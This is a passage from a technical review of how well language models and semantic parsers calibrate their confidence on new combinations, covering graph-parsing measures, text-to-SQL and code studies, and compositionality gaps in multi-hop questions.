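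Running the queries and comparing their results avoids this error, but if the reference query returns nothing, any other query that returns nothing will pass. A stricter version runs each query on a suite of databases and requires the results to match on all of them. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme scored one model, T5-base, this way on Spider, a set of questions about databases, it was generally less overconfident than under exact match. It was still overconfident at every confidence level, so exact match accounted for only part of the overconfidence.

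The confidence and the scoring also need to refer to the same event. Suppose two equivalent queries are the only plausible answers, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. If annotators write each form equally often, scoring by exact match counts the model as right half of the time, so 0.5 is calibrated. If the test instead runs the queries and compares their results, the model is always right, so 0.5 is much too low.

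This could distort a comparison between familiar and new combinations. If the new combinations need longer queries, as in the hardest CFQ splits, there will usually be more equivalent ways to write each query. Exact match would then reject more correct answers for the new combinations, and the model would appear more overconfident on them even if nothing else had changed.

### Confidence in one node or edge

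A meaning graph has nodes for the things and actions in a sentence and edges for the relations between them. Getting a confidence for one edge is difficult because the model writes the graph as a string, so the probability of the edge's label depends on everything before it in that string, including unrelated parts of the graph. The Graph Autoregressive Process (GAP) estimates a probability that depends only on the sentence and the edge's parent (the element directly above it in the graph). Lin and colleagues use GAP in their parser to find the doubtful parts of a graph.

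It works as follows:

1. The parser keeps several likely outputs instead of one, using beam search, a procedure that extends the most probable partial outputs at each step.
2. In each output, the method groups the tokens that make up one node or edge and multiplies their probabilities.
3. It gives each output $y_k$ a weight that depends on that output's total probability for the sentence $x$:

$$\pi_k = \frac{p(y_k \mid x)^{1/t}}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)^{1/t}}$$

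4. It averages the element's probability across the outputs using these weights, and counts it as zero wherever the element is missing. This gives the element's overall, or marginal, probability.
5. To get its probability given its parent, it repeats the average using only the outputs that contain the parent, with weights that again add up to 1.

The temperature $t$ controls how much the best output dominates. A lower value gives it more weight.

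For example, suppose a parser keeps four outputs for "The baby liked the hedgehog". The element of interest is the edge that marks the hedgehog as the thing liked, and its parent is the node for "like".

| Output | Probability of the output | Weight at $t = 1$ | Contains "like" | Probability of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.2 | Yes | Edge missing |
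| 4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | No | Edge missing |

The edge's marginal probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. To condition on "like", the method drops the fourth output and rescales the other weights to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The edge's probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.60. This is higher because uncertainty about the verb no longer lowers it. At $t = 0.5$, the conditional probability would be 0.70.

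Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole graph $G$ with nodes $N$ and edges $E$, where $\text{pa}$ stands for an element's parent or parents:

$$p(G \mid x) = \prod_{n \in N} p(n \mid \text{pa}(n), x) \prod_{e \in E} p(e \mid \text{pa}(e), x)$$

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Parsing for Complex Graphs by Exploiting Structure and Uncertainty*, show a model's graph for the sentence "You send me the wrong camcorder". The graph has eight nodes and seven edges. One node, labelled only as a generic entity, has a probability of 0.43, and one edge has 0.32. The other nodes are all at 0.85 or above and the other edges at 0.94 or above. The product of all fifteen probabilities is about 0.10 and their mean is about 0.90. A user who saw only the product or the mean would not know that most of the doubt concerns one node and one edge.

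The estimate depends on which outputs the beam contains. If the parser makes the same wrong connection in all of them, that connection will get a high probability. Beam search also keeps only the most likely outputs, which often differ only in small details, so it can miss a substantially different reading of the sentence.

### Compositional Expected Calibration Error

*On Compositional Uncertainty Quantification for Seq2seq Graph Parsing* (Lin, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Compositional Expected Calibration Error (CECE), a version of ECE that uses these probabilities. CECE treats each node or edge as a separate answer, which is correct if it matches an element of the reference graph. The confidence for each element is the probability the model gives it. The calculation follows the usual ECE formula, with $N$ counting graph elements instead of whole outputs. If a graph of fifteen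 elements has one wrong edge, ordinary ECE counts the whole graph as one wrong answer, while CECE counts fourteen right answers and one wrong one.

Lin, Phan and colleagues evaluated CECE on three graph-parsing tasks across ten domains, and report that it reflected the shift between domains better than ECE on whole sequences. This supports CECE as a measure of general shift, but not as a measure of shift in which only the combinations are new.

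They also tested whether the probabilities were useful by letting the model send a limited number of subgraphs (pieces of a graph) to a person for review. Sending the most uncertain ones reduced errors by 30% on average compared with sending random ones. The average prediction error was within 0.33 of that from an ideal selection. This is good evidence that the probabilities help locate errors, but it mainly concerns discrimination, because choosing what to review requires only a good ranking.

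CECE can be calculated separately for nodes and edges, which is useful here because edges represent how the parts fit together. In their later study, Lin, Yuan and colleagues calculated both for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model. They tested it on requests to a digital assistant (SMCalFlow) and customers' emails to online shops (Ecommerce), giving it worked examples chosen in three ways.

| Data | How they chose the examples | CECE, nodes | CECE, edges |
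|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | Shared words | 0.225 | 0.301 |
| SMCalFlow | Similar sentence encodings | 0.229 | 0.294 |
| SMCalFlow | At random | 0.325 | 0.430 |
| Ecommerce | Shared words | 0.112 | 0.209 |
| Ecommerce | Similar sentence encodings | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| Ecommerce | At random | 0.150 | 0.254 |

The error is larger for edges in every row, by 0.07 to 0.10. One would expect this if models were worse at judging how parts combine than at judging the parts. But edges may just be harder, and the study did not check which combinations were new to GPT-3.5. CECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a study of overconfidence would also need to report average confidence and accuracy for edges.

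Measuring confidence element by element also misses omissions, because an element the model left out has no confidence score. For example, every element in a CFQ query that leaves out the word "female" could be correct, and the query would count as a failure only if it were judged as a whole.

### Sampled answers grouped by meaning

Free text has no fixed set of nodes and edges to compare, and it allows many more ways to give the same answer than a query language does. Sampling agreement deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

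In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample answers using the model's unaltered probabilities, then use another language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all become the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group of matching answers, and they count the model as right if that group matches the reference.

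Grouping answers by meaning can change the most common answer as well as its confidence. Suppose that ten attempts at the question about Hamlet's country produce "Denmark" four times, "Copenhagen" three times, "It's Copenhagen" twice and "The capital is Copenhagen" once. "Denmark" is the most common string, with a confidence of 0.4, but grouping the three phrasings of Copenhagen makes Copenhagen the most common answer, with a confidence of 0.6.

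Answers must be grouped by the same standard the test uses to mark them. If the grouping model grouped "a city in Denmark" with "Copenhagen", agreement would rise, even though a strict marker might reject the vaguer answer. The definition allows any grouping rule, so one could also group all database queries that return the same result, which would avoid much of the trouble that exact match causes.

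Using a small number of samples introduces its own bias. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, one of which is right. Each answer's true share is 0.5, but in ten samples one usually comes out ahead by chance, and the share of the more common answer averages 0.62. That answer is right only half the time, so the model looks overconfident by 0.12. With 100 samples, the bias falls to 0.04. A study that compares familiar and new combinations needs enough samples to keep this bias small, because it is largest where the model is most divided.

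With enough samples, the method can work well. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with only pretraining were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models trained further to follow instructions often weren't. Checking whether samples agree also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as always answering "Denmark".

### One response or many attempts

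When a model answers the same question differently each time, "How likely is it to be right?" has two meanings. A user who has just read "Copenhagen" wants to know whether that response is correct. A system that decides whether to give the question to this model needs an estimate of how often the model would get it right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these response calibration and capability calibration.

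In the Hamlet example, six of ten samples are right. The ideal confidence in a response is 1 for "Copenhagen" and 0 for "Denmark". The ideal confidence in the model's capability is about 0.6, whichever answer it happens to give. Yang and colleagues derive how the corresponding Brier scores are related. If a method gives a question the confidence $s$ regardless of the response, and the model is right on a share $\mu$ of its attempts, then

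$$\text{average response Brier} = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu).$$

The term $(s-\mu)^2$ is the capability Brier score, and $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variation between the model's attempts. With $s = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.6$, the capability score is 0.09 and the response score is 0.33. Lowering $s$ to 0.6 reduces the capability score to zero but leaves the response score at 0.24. Only a method that uses the response, such as P(True) with the proposed answer in the prompt, could reduce it further.

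Yang and colleagues estimated $\mu$ from 100 responses to each question, using three open models and seven sets of questions. The standard error of this estimate is 0.05 when $\mu$ is 0.5. On trivia questions, a single response was a poor measure of capability. Among the questions that one model got wrong on a given attempt, its accuracy over many attempts ranged from 0 to 1.

Sampling agreement can estimate either quantity only if the most common answer is usually right. If the correct answer is "Copenhagen", a model that answers "Denmark" nine times and "Copenhagen" once has an agreement of 0.9 but a capability of 0.1. Yang and colleagues also tested methods that need no sampling, and found that linear probes applied to the question alone offered a good balance between computation and accuracy.

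Tests of new combinations usually mark one response per question, so they can't distinguish a model that never combines the facts from one that does so half of the time. A confidence of 0.5 in a particular response could be badly wrong for either model. As an estimate of capability, 0.5 would be much too high for the first model and exactly right for the second.

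## Does a semantic parser become less confident on unfamiliar sentences?

It depends on the task. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that confidence and accuracy both fell as requests to a digital assistant became more unusual, but confidence rose as questions about databases became more unusual. The models are old and have at most 16 billion parameters, but the study examines possible causes in more detail than most later work.

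### Assistant requests and database questions

The study uses four datasets. In SMCalFlow and TreeDST, the parser translates requests to a digital assistant, such as "Do I have anything going on tonight?", into programs. Each of these datasets has over 100,000 training examples. In Spider and CoSQL, the parser translates questions about databases into SQL. CoSQL's questions come from conversations with several turns. Spider has only 7,794 training examples, and CoSQL has 6,598.

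Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme fine-tuned seven networks with 60 to 770 million parameters, training them further on the examples in each dataset. They also tested four Codegen models, with 350 million to 16 billion parameters, in a few-shot setting, with no training on the task but five similar examples in each prompt.

On the assistant data, all the fine-tuned networks were fairly well calibrated on single tokens. The few-shot models had a higher ECE on SMCalFlow, which grew with model size up to 6 billion parameters, then dropped slightly at 16 billion. The few-shot models and one fine-tuned network, BART-large, were noticeably overconfident on a group of tokens that included many parentheses and other common symbols. This overconfidence probably had little to do with how the meaningful parts of a program fit together.

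On the database questions, every network was substantially overconfident, including the ones that were well calibrated on assistant requests.

For whole programs, calibration depended on how the token probabilities were combined. On SMCalFlow, using the lowest token probability gave an ECE of 6.23 percentage points for BART-large and 8.29 for T5-large, while using the mean gave 16.85 and 18.01. The choice made almost no difference for MISO, a network designed to produce graphs (5.57 with the minimum and 5.49 with the mean). The later results for whole programs use the minimum, so "well calibrated" here means well calibrated by that measure.

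The small size of the database collections could explain the difference between the tasks. To test this, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained T5-small on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, the same number as in Spider. Its ECE rose from 1.27 to 2.40, still far below the 7.64 on Spider. (These appear to be token-level figures, so they aren't comparable with the 6.23 above.) By this test, the amount of data accounts for less than a fifth of the difference. But the test matched only the number of examples. SMCalFlow's examples all concern one assistant, while Spider and CoSQL share 200 databases, each with its own tables and columns, so a network sees far fewer examples of each database.

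### Unusual wording

To find out how confidence responds to unfamiliar inputs, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured each input's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a language model. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. They trained a small language model from scratch on the inputs in each training set, so its perplexity reflected only what the parser could have learned from those inputs, not from pretraining.

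They then grouped the test items by the parser's confidence and plotted each group's average confidence and accuracy against its average perplexity. On SMCalFlow, accuracy and confidence fell at similar rates as perplexity rose. On Spider, accuracy was only weakly related to perplexity while confidence rose with it, so the parsers became more overconfident as the wording became less predictable. Two of the Spider groups had very high perplexity because they contained many words missing from training, such as names of countries, but removing these groups did not change the pattern.

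The Spider result is less certain than the SMCalFlow one. Spider has 1,034 test questions, compared with 13,496 for SMCalFlow, and each point in the plot is an average over a group, so a few groups could determine the slope.

High perplexity is also a form of general shift, and it can occur with familiar combinations as well as new ones. In the example from Keysers and colleagues, "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" is a new combination, but its words and sentence pattern all occur in training, so its perplexity might be quite low. A question with a familiar structure and an unfamiliar country name would have a high perplexity. The plots show how confidence changes with unusual wording, but it could change quite differently when ordinary words are arranged in a new way.

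### Harder queries and confident errors

Spider has difficulty labels, from easy to extra-hard, based on the kinds of operation in the correct query. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme calculated the ECE of T5-large at each level, averaging over three training runs. The ECE generally increased with difficulty, and was about twice as high for extra-hard queries as for easy ones, because confidence didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

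This could be the effect Michael and colleagues found with ages at death, where confidence followed accuracy only loosely. The labels depend on what a query contains, not on whether its combination of operations occurred in training, so the result doesn't show that novelty has any effect beyond that of difficulty.

Strict marking explains only part of the overconfidence on Spider. Besides marking answers by running the queries, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tried counting an answer as right if the reference query appeared anywhere among the parser's most probable outputs. This should help when a parser splits its probability between two equivalent queries, but the parser still looked more overconfident than when they ran its queries.

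Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also used confidence to divide the assistant data into easy and hard test sets. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the confidence scores from MISO, BART-large and T5-large, which was 0.86 for SMCalFlow and 0.85 for TreeDST. An item went into the hard set if any of the three networks scored below the threshold. Because the networks often had low confidence on different items, the hard sets contain 40% of SMCalFlow's test items and 50% of TreeDST's.

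| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on hard set (%) | Accuracy on easy set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | MISO | 53.4 | 96.1 |
| SMCalFlow | BART-large | 62.7 | 96.2 |
| SMCalFlow | T5-large | 60.3 | 96.3 |
| TreeDST | MISO | 80.3 | 94.4 |
| TreeDST | BART-large | 85.0 | 98.7 |
| TreeDST | T5-large | 84.1 | 98.6 |

Low confidence was clearly a useful warning on this data, but some errors occurred where confidence was high. Based on the set sizes and accuracies, about 12% of T5-large's errors on SMCalFlow were in the easy set, where all three networks were confident.

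Like ReaCT, the hard sets contain items the researchers chose for low confidence, so they can be used to test accuracy but not calibration. Measuring only the hard set would miss that 12%.

### A neural parser with a rule-based backup

The graph-parsing study by Lin and colleagues is more encouraging. They fine-tuned T5-large to translate newspaper sentences into meaning graphs, then tested it on newspaper text and seven other collections, including Wikipedia articles, customer emails, tourist brochures and transcripts of people arranging meetings. They compared it with ACE, a parser that follows a grammar written by linguists. ACE is less sensitive than T5 to a change in subject matter, but it returns nothing if it can't find an analysis that the grammar allows.

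On the two largest collections, the neural parser's nodes and edges were sorted by probability and divided into equal-sized groups. In the lowest-probability groups, the neural parser was right less than 50% of the time, while ACE, which uses a grammar, was right over 90% of the time on the same parts of the graphs. So the neural parser's confidence helped locate its errors even in unfamiliar text.

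However, the plot leaves out every prediction with a probability above about 0.99999, and Lin and colleagues note that most predictions are that certain. The plot therefore can't show how often the parser was wrong when it was nearly certain. If the parser made 100,000 predictions, 90,000 of them nearly certain, and 1% of those were wrong, the plot would leave out 900 extremely confident errors.

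The plot also shows each group's accuracy but not its average confidence, so it gives little evidence about calibration, though it gives good evidence of discrimination. If the lowest group had an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 45%, the parser would be overconfident there by 0.25, even though its low confidence was a useful warning.

### How the system chooses between the parsers

Lin and colleagues combine the two parsers one node or edge at a time. They merge the neural parser's five most probable graphs into a single structure that lists the candidates for each node and edge. Starting at the top of the graph, the system gives every candidate $v$ a score and keeps the highest:

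$$R(v) = \alpha \ln p(v \mid \text{pa}(v), x) + (1-\alpha) \ln p_0(v)$$

Here $p$ is the neural parser's probability for the candidate given its parent in the graph and the sentence $x$. The term $\ln p_0(v)$ represents ACE's opinion. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the choice, it is 1 if the candidate is in ACE's graph and 0 if it is not. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much the neural parser counts:

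$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b - H/T)}}, \qquad H = -\ln p$$

Lin and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.25. With these values, $\alpha$ is about 0.56 when the neural parser is certain and drops quickly as the parser's probability falls.

For example, suppose the neural parser prefers one of an edge's two candidates and ACE's graph contains the other. In the table, $H$ comes from the neural parser's preferred candidate, and the resulting $\alpha$ applies to both.

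| Probability of the neural parser's choice | $\alpha$ | Score of the neural parser's choice | Score of ACE's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 | −0.005 | −2.01 | Keep the neural parser's choice |
| 0.6 | 0.008 | −0.004 | 0.99 | Switch to ACE's choice |

With two candidates, the system switches when the neural parser's probability drops to about 0.9. It can therefore correct errors the neural parser makes with lower confidence, but not those it makes with higher confidence.

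Lin and colleagues score the graphs with SMATCH, an F1 score for matching nodes and edges, given here out of 100. The last column covers only the sentences that ACE could parse.

| Text | Neural parser | ACE | Combined | ACE, where it found a parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (same source as training) | 96.56 | 87.14 | 96.77 | 90.94 |
| Wikipedia | 90.12 | 80.25 | 90.04 | 90.42 |
| Customer emails | 93.15 | 97.25 | 97.37 | 98.36 |
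| Average of all eight | 92.06 | 92.02 | 94.86 | 94.60 |

The combined system's error, measured as the distance from a perfect score, was 35.26% lower than the neural parser's and 35.60% lower than ACE's. Much of the improvement over ACE seems to come from sentences that ACE couldn't parse, since ACE averaged 94.60 on the sentences it could.

Using confidence for each node and edge also worked better than simpler combinations. An earlier method that weighted the two parsers by their confidence in the whole graph averaged 94.01, and a voting method that ignored confidence averaged 85.16.

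In the customer emails, the neural parser handled only 68% of compounds such as "pilot union" correctly, while ACE got 95.5% right and the combined system 94.9%. The combined system keeps the neural parser's choice when its probability is very high, so most of the neural parser's errors on compounds probably came with lower confidence. If the compounds were new pairs of familiar words, this would suggest that the parser tends to be less confident when it gets new combinations wrong, but Lin and colleagues didn't check which pairs occurred in the training data.

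### Why the two studies could both be right

Confidence was a helpful warning for Lin and colleagues but went in the wrong direction on Spider. There are several possible reasons.

Lin and colleagues mainly report results on discrimination, while Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured calibration. A parser can do well on one and badly on the other.

Leaving out the near-certain predictions may also have made the graph parser look better. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme included every confidence level, so confident errors counted in full.

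The tasks also differ. The meaning graphs follow the same grammar in every collection, whether the sentence comes from a newspaper or a customer, but on Spider the parser has to work with databases it didn't see in training. A question in ordinary wording can still be difficult because the answer requires joining three unfamiliar tables. Perplexity would then predict difficulty poorly, which fits its weak relation to accuracy on Spider. This difference between the tasks would not explain why confidence rose, though. Strict marking doesn't explain the rise either, because a parser's confidence doesn't depend on how its queries are marked.

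These explanations are compatible, but the studies can't show how much each contributes because they used different networks, data and measures. Applying both sets of measures to the same parser would help. Even then, a test on unusual wording or a new domain would measure the effect of distribution shift in general. Isolating the effect of new combinations requires a test set that differs from the training data only in how it combines familiar concepts.

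### Query structures held out of fine-tuning

A limited search found one text-to-SQL study that comes close to testing this. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) reduced each query in a corrected version of Spider to a template by replacing table names, column names and values with placeholders. For example, `SELECT ATTRIBUTE FROM TABLE WHERE ATTRIBUTE = NUMERIC` covers every query that looks up one column by a number in another. The training and test sets had different templates but used the same databases, so the parser had to arrange familiar pieces of SQL in new ways.

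They compared this with a test on new databases and a test on queries that were longer than those in training but used only tokens that occurred in training. They fine-tuned T5-large, T5-3B and Llama 3 8B. For Llama, they tried both updating all the weights and using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also prompted GPT-4 with five similar examples per prompt.

The templates were missing from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data for all the models may have included SQL of the same form. The combinations are therefore only presumed to be new to the models.

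Accuracy on the new templates was between 67% and 86%, compared with 63–77% on new databases and 24–66% on longer queries, so the new templates weren't especially hard. To test whether the models' confidence could be used to distinguish right queries from wrong ones, Somov and Tutubalina measured uncertainty at the most uncertain token in each query for the fine-tuned models, and used the average log probability for GPT-4. They then fitted a filter, based on a mixture of two normal distributions, that rejected queries with high uncertainty.

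A useful filter rejects a much larger share of the wrong queries than of the right ones. Their figures imply the following rates, with the share of wrong queries rejected before the slash and the share of right queries rejected after it:

| System | New databases (%) | New templates (%) | Longer queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 80 / 34 | 62 / 67 | 83 / 83 |
| T5-3B | 82 / 63 | 61 / 45 | 85 / 60 |
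| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 66 / 52 | 96 / 100 | 93 / 90 |
| Llama 3 8B, all weights | 76 / 61 | 91 / 75 | 88 / 95 |
| GPT-4 | 98 / 75 | 87 / 98 | 85 / 96 |

The filter rejected wrong queries more often than right ones for all five systems when the databases were new, but for only two when the templates were new. The models' uncertainty therefore seems to have predicted errors less well when the structure of the query was new than when the database was new, even though the new templates were no harder for most of the systems.

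That would be one of the most direct results on the subject, but it is not well established. The results for the T5 models on new templates varied greatly between training runs. The type of filter also mattered. With a simple threshold instead of the mixture, GPT-4's figures on new templates were 73% and 46%, which would make the filter fairly useful. Somov and Tutubalina also did not run the same test on a random split of the questions, which would show how well the filter works when the templates are familiar.

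They also report that no model was well calibrated on any of these three tests, even after they adjusted the scores using part of the same test data. This is hard to interpret because an adjustment can calibrate even an uninformative score by giving every query the average accuracy. The remaining error may therefore reflect small samples as well as poor scores.

Two other findings fit the idea that familiar parts keep confidence high. On a clinical dataset in which some questions have no answer in the database, the filter was better at detecting those questions than wrong queries for answerable ones. Among the T5 models' wrong queries, the filter's confidence showed no clear relation to a query's length or to the number of tables and columns in it. Somov and Tutubalina had expected more uncertainty for longer and more complex errors.

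### Newer models for SQL and code

Other recent studies show that confidence is still unreliable when models write SQL or code, but the studies do not separate new query structures from familiar ones.

*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* reports an unadjusted ECE on Spider of 0.16 for T5-3B and 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models had similar accuracy, apparently around 80%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most about 0.2 to the ECE, so a large part of Llama's calibration error must be underconfidence.

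Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found the reverse on Spider, and a likely reason is that the two studies measured confidence differently. The newer study used the probability of the whole query, which falls with length and is lower when several equivalent queries are possible. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.06 for T5-3B and 0.04 for Llama, which shows that rescaling the confidence scores could remove most of the error. It left the AUROC unchanged at about 0.72 and 0.71, so the models' confidence remained only a moderate guide to which queries were right. A larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, was also poorly calibrated on BIRD, a collection with more complex queries and messier data, with an ECE of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.67 before adjustment.

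Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI and open models on the same two collections. They found the mean token probability the most stable way to combine probabilities. This seems to contradict the earlier preference for the minimum, but they compared the mean with the product, not the minimum. Their best method also first removed tokens that don't affect the result, such as optional keywords, which leaves fewer routine tokens to mask a doubtful one. It also added together the probabilities of equivalent forms, such as two ways of writing "not equal to".

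For general code, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured the confidence of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of programming tasks, and ran tests to check each program. On the simpler two collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, mean token confidence was usually above 0.9 for both passing and failing programs, and the two averages differed by 0.02 or less. They tried 17 uncertainty measures calculated from the finished programs, including disagreement between samples, and the best AUROC for any model and collection was just under 0.70.

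The third collection, BigCodeBench, has 1,140 tasks that draw on 723 functions from 139 software libraries. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks. Its average confidence was higher on the programs that failed (0.956) than on those that passed (0.943). Rathnasuriya and Yang found that none of the quarter of its programs with the highest confidence passed, although about 19 would have if confidence had been unrelated to correctness. Average confidence in the least confident tenth of tokens was also higher for failing programs (0.73) than for passing ones (0.60). OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder did not show this reversal, so it is not a general property of code models.

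These tasks probably require many combinations of functions that the models rarely or never saw in training. A model that knows each function well could write every line confidently and still connect the functions wrongly. But BigCodeBench also has longer and more complicated instructions than the other collections, and Rathnasuriya and Yang did not sort the tasks by novelty, so the result could be due to difficulty alone.

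Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased confidence in failing programs. On MBPP+, OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates passing programs from failing ones, stayed close to 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

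None of these studies includes a leading model from 2026. Such models make fewer errors, but the results for CodeLlama, OpenCoder and Llama 3.1 give little reason to assume that more accurate models are better calibrated. Researchers could test this on new query structures by evaluating a current model on both Somov and Tutubalina's template split and a random split, with the two sets of questions matched for difficulty.

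## Does confidence fall when known facts must be chained?

Each step of a multi-hop question can be asked separately, so it is easy to check whether a model knows the individual facts. The most direct evidence on confidence comes from a study of a small open model, whose confidence fell only slightly on multi-hop questions while its accuracy fell a great deal. However, that study did not test the steps separately, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from combining facts and how much from not knowing them.

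### How large the compositionality gap is

The term "compositionality gap" comes from Ofir Press and colleagues, who in 2022 tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, the models consistently failed some combined questions whose steps they could answer. The gap is the percentage of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose steps it gets right. For example, a model that answers both steps correctly for 60 questions but gets 15 of the combined questions wrong has a gap of 25%.

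Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test in 2025 with newer models and 18 kinds of task. Some tasks chained facts, such as finding the country that contains Mount Rainier National Park (the United States) and then that country's capital (Washington, D.C.). Others chained operations, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, or finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by one to complete, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

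The comparison of many models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, used four of the tasks, with 100 examples each. In OLMo 2, another family of open models, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Extra size helped less and less, and the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did as well as the instruction-tuned one with 405 billion. Reasoning before answering reduced DeepSeek's gap from 41% to 31%.

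The test format probably makes some of these gaps larger than they would be in ordinary use. A model that has to answer in a word or two can't write down the intermediate result, so unless it reasons first, it has to combine the steps all at once. Exact matching adds to the problem. The reference answer for "bogus" is "auténtico", by way of "authentic", so a model that thought of "genuine" and wrote "genuino" would fail the combined question even if it had given the expected answer to each step when asked separately.

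The gap also varies widely between tasks. When Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters got all the steps right, it still failed the combined question 20% of the time on its best task and every time on its worst. Across the 18 tasks, how often it got all the steps right did not correlate with how often it also solved the combined question ($r^2$ = 0.00). A confidence score based only on the model's performance on the steps would therefore have done little to predict which tasks it could do. At most, the combinations can be presumed new to the model.

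### Combining facts from documents

A model can fail to combine facts even when its prompt contains them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents and a question that required both. For example, models had to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says she was chief of protocol.

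Meng and colleagues started from existing English questions and removed any that the models could answer without all of the documents, which makes it unlikely that a model could just recall the final answer. They then translated the material into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and tested Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the combined questions and on each step.

They report that the model answered both steps correctly for up to 18% of the combined questions it got wrong. This isn't a share of the questions whose steps it knew, so it isn't comparable with the gaps above. The 18% comes from the setting where the question and both documents were in Chinese. When the languages were mixed, the highest figure was 11%, for questions in English.

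Gemma's rate of failing to combine steps on Chinese questions rises from 18% to roughly 32% if the denominator is the questions where it answered both steps correctly, rather than the questions it got wrong. Suppose it gets 32 of 100 questions right, which is about its score for word overlap with the correct answers. Of the 68 it gets wrong, it answered both steps correctly in 18%, or about 12. Meng and colleagues found that 20% of right answers came with at least one failed step, which leaves about 26 with both steps right. Gemma therefore answered both steps correctly in about 38 questions and failed to combine them in 12, a gap of about 32%.

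When the languages were mixed and the question was in Chinese, the model had failed the first step in 33% of the combined questions it got right. It still seemed to use the first document, which accounted for at least a third of the documents' measured influence on the answer. Adding other documents on similar topics also sharply reduced its scores on these questions. The model may be able to use a fact that it can't state when asked. Some of the failures could also come from how answers were marked, for example if the model named the right person in the wrong language.

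Asking the model to think step by step only partly solved its failures to combine known facts. Also giving it the two smaller questions raised its average word-overlap score on these cases from 7% to 40%. This suggests that part of the difficulty is working out which steps the question requires.

Meng and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, but their results affect what one can infer from a model's confidence in each step.

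### What confidence in the steps implies

Suppose a model gets the first step of a question right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. If the two are independent, it gets both right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it then fails to combine them 20% of the time, its accuracy on the combined question is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. Multiplying the step confidences would therefore overstate accuracy by about 0.14, using the lower one would overstate it by about 0.22, and averaging them by about 0.27.

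The calculation assumes that the model's confidence in each step is calibrated. It also requires testing the second step with the correct intermediate answer supplied, since a model may know Denmark's capital without knowing that Hamlet's country is Denmark.

The calculation also assumes independence, which can fail if both facts concern the same obscure subject, because a model that knows one is then more likely to know the other. Dependence makes little difference in this example. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of knowing both must lie between 0.70 and 0.80 however the two are related, so accuracy after combination failures lies between 0.56 and 0.64. Dependence matters more when the model is less likely to know each fact. If each probability is 0.5, the chance of knowing both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

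The calculation also assumes that no answer is right by a shortcut, so that an error in either step always leads to a wrong final answer. Without this assumption, accuracy is

$$A = k(1-g) + (1-k)s$$

where $k$ is the probability of knowing both steps, $g$ is the compositionality gap, and $s$ is the chance of a right answer when at least one step is wrong. With $k = 0.72$, $g = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, accuracy is 0.576 + 0.14 = 0.716. The product of the step confidences would then look almost perfectly calibrated, but only because lucky answers had made up for the failures to combine. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether two films come from the same country, could produce this result.

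The English results of Meng and colleagues suggest a smaller correction. When everything was in English, 12% of the right answers came with at least one failed step. If the same were true in this example, 0.576 would be 88% of the total accuracy, so the total would be about 0.65. The product would still be too high, but by 0.07 instead of 0.14.

The gap depends on the model and the task, so multiplying every combined confidence by 0.8 would fix the remaining overconfidence only where the gap is 20%. With a gap of 72%, the figure for the smallest Llama 3 model, accuracy in the original example would be only 0.20. Longer chains add more opportunities for failure. With three steps at 0.9 each and a 20% failure rate at each of the two joins, the product is 0.73 and accuracy is 0.47.

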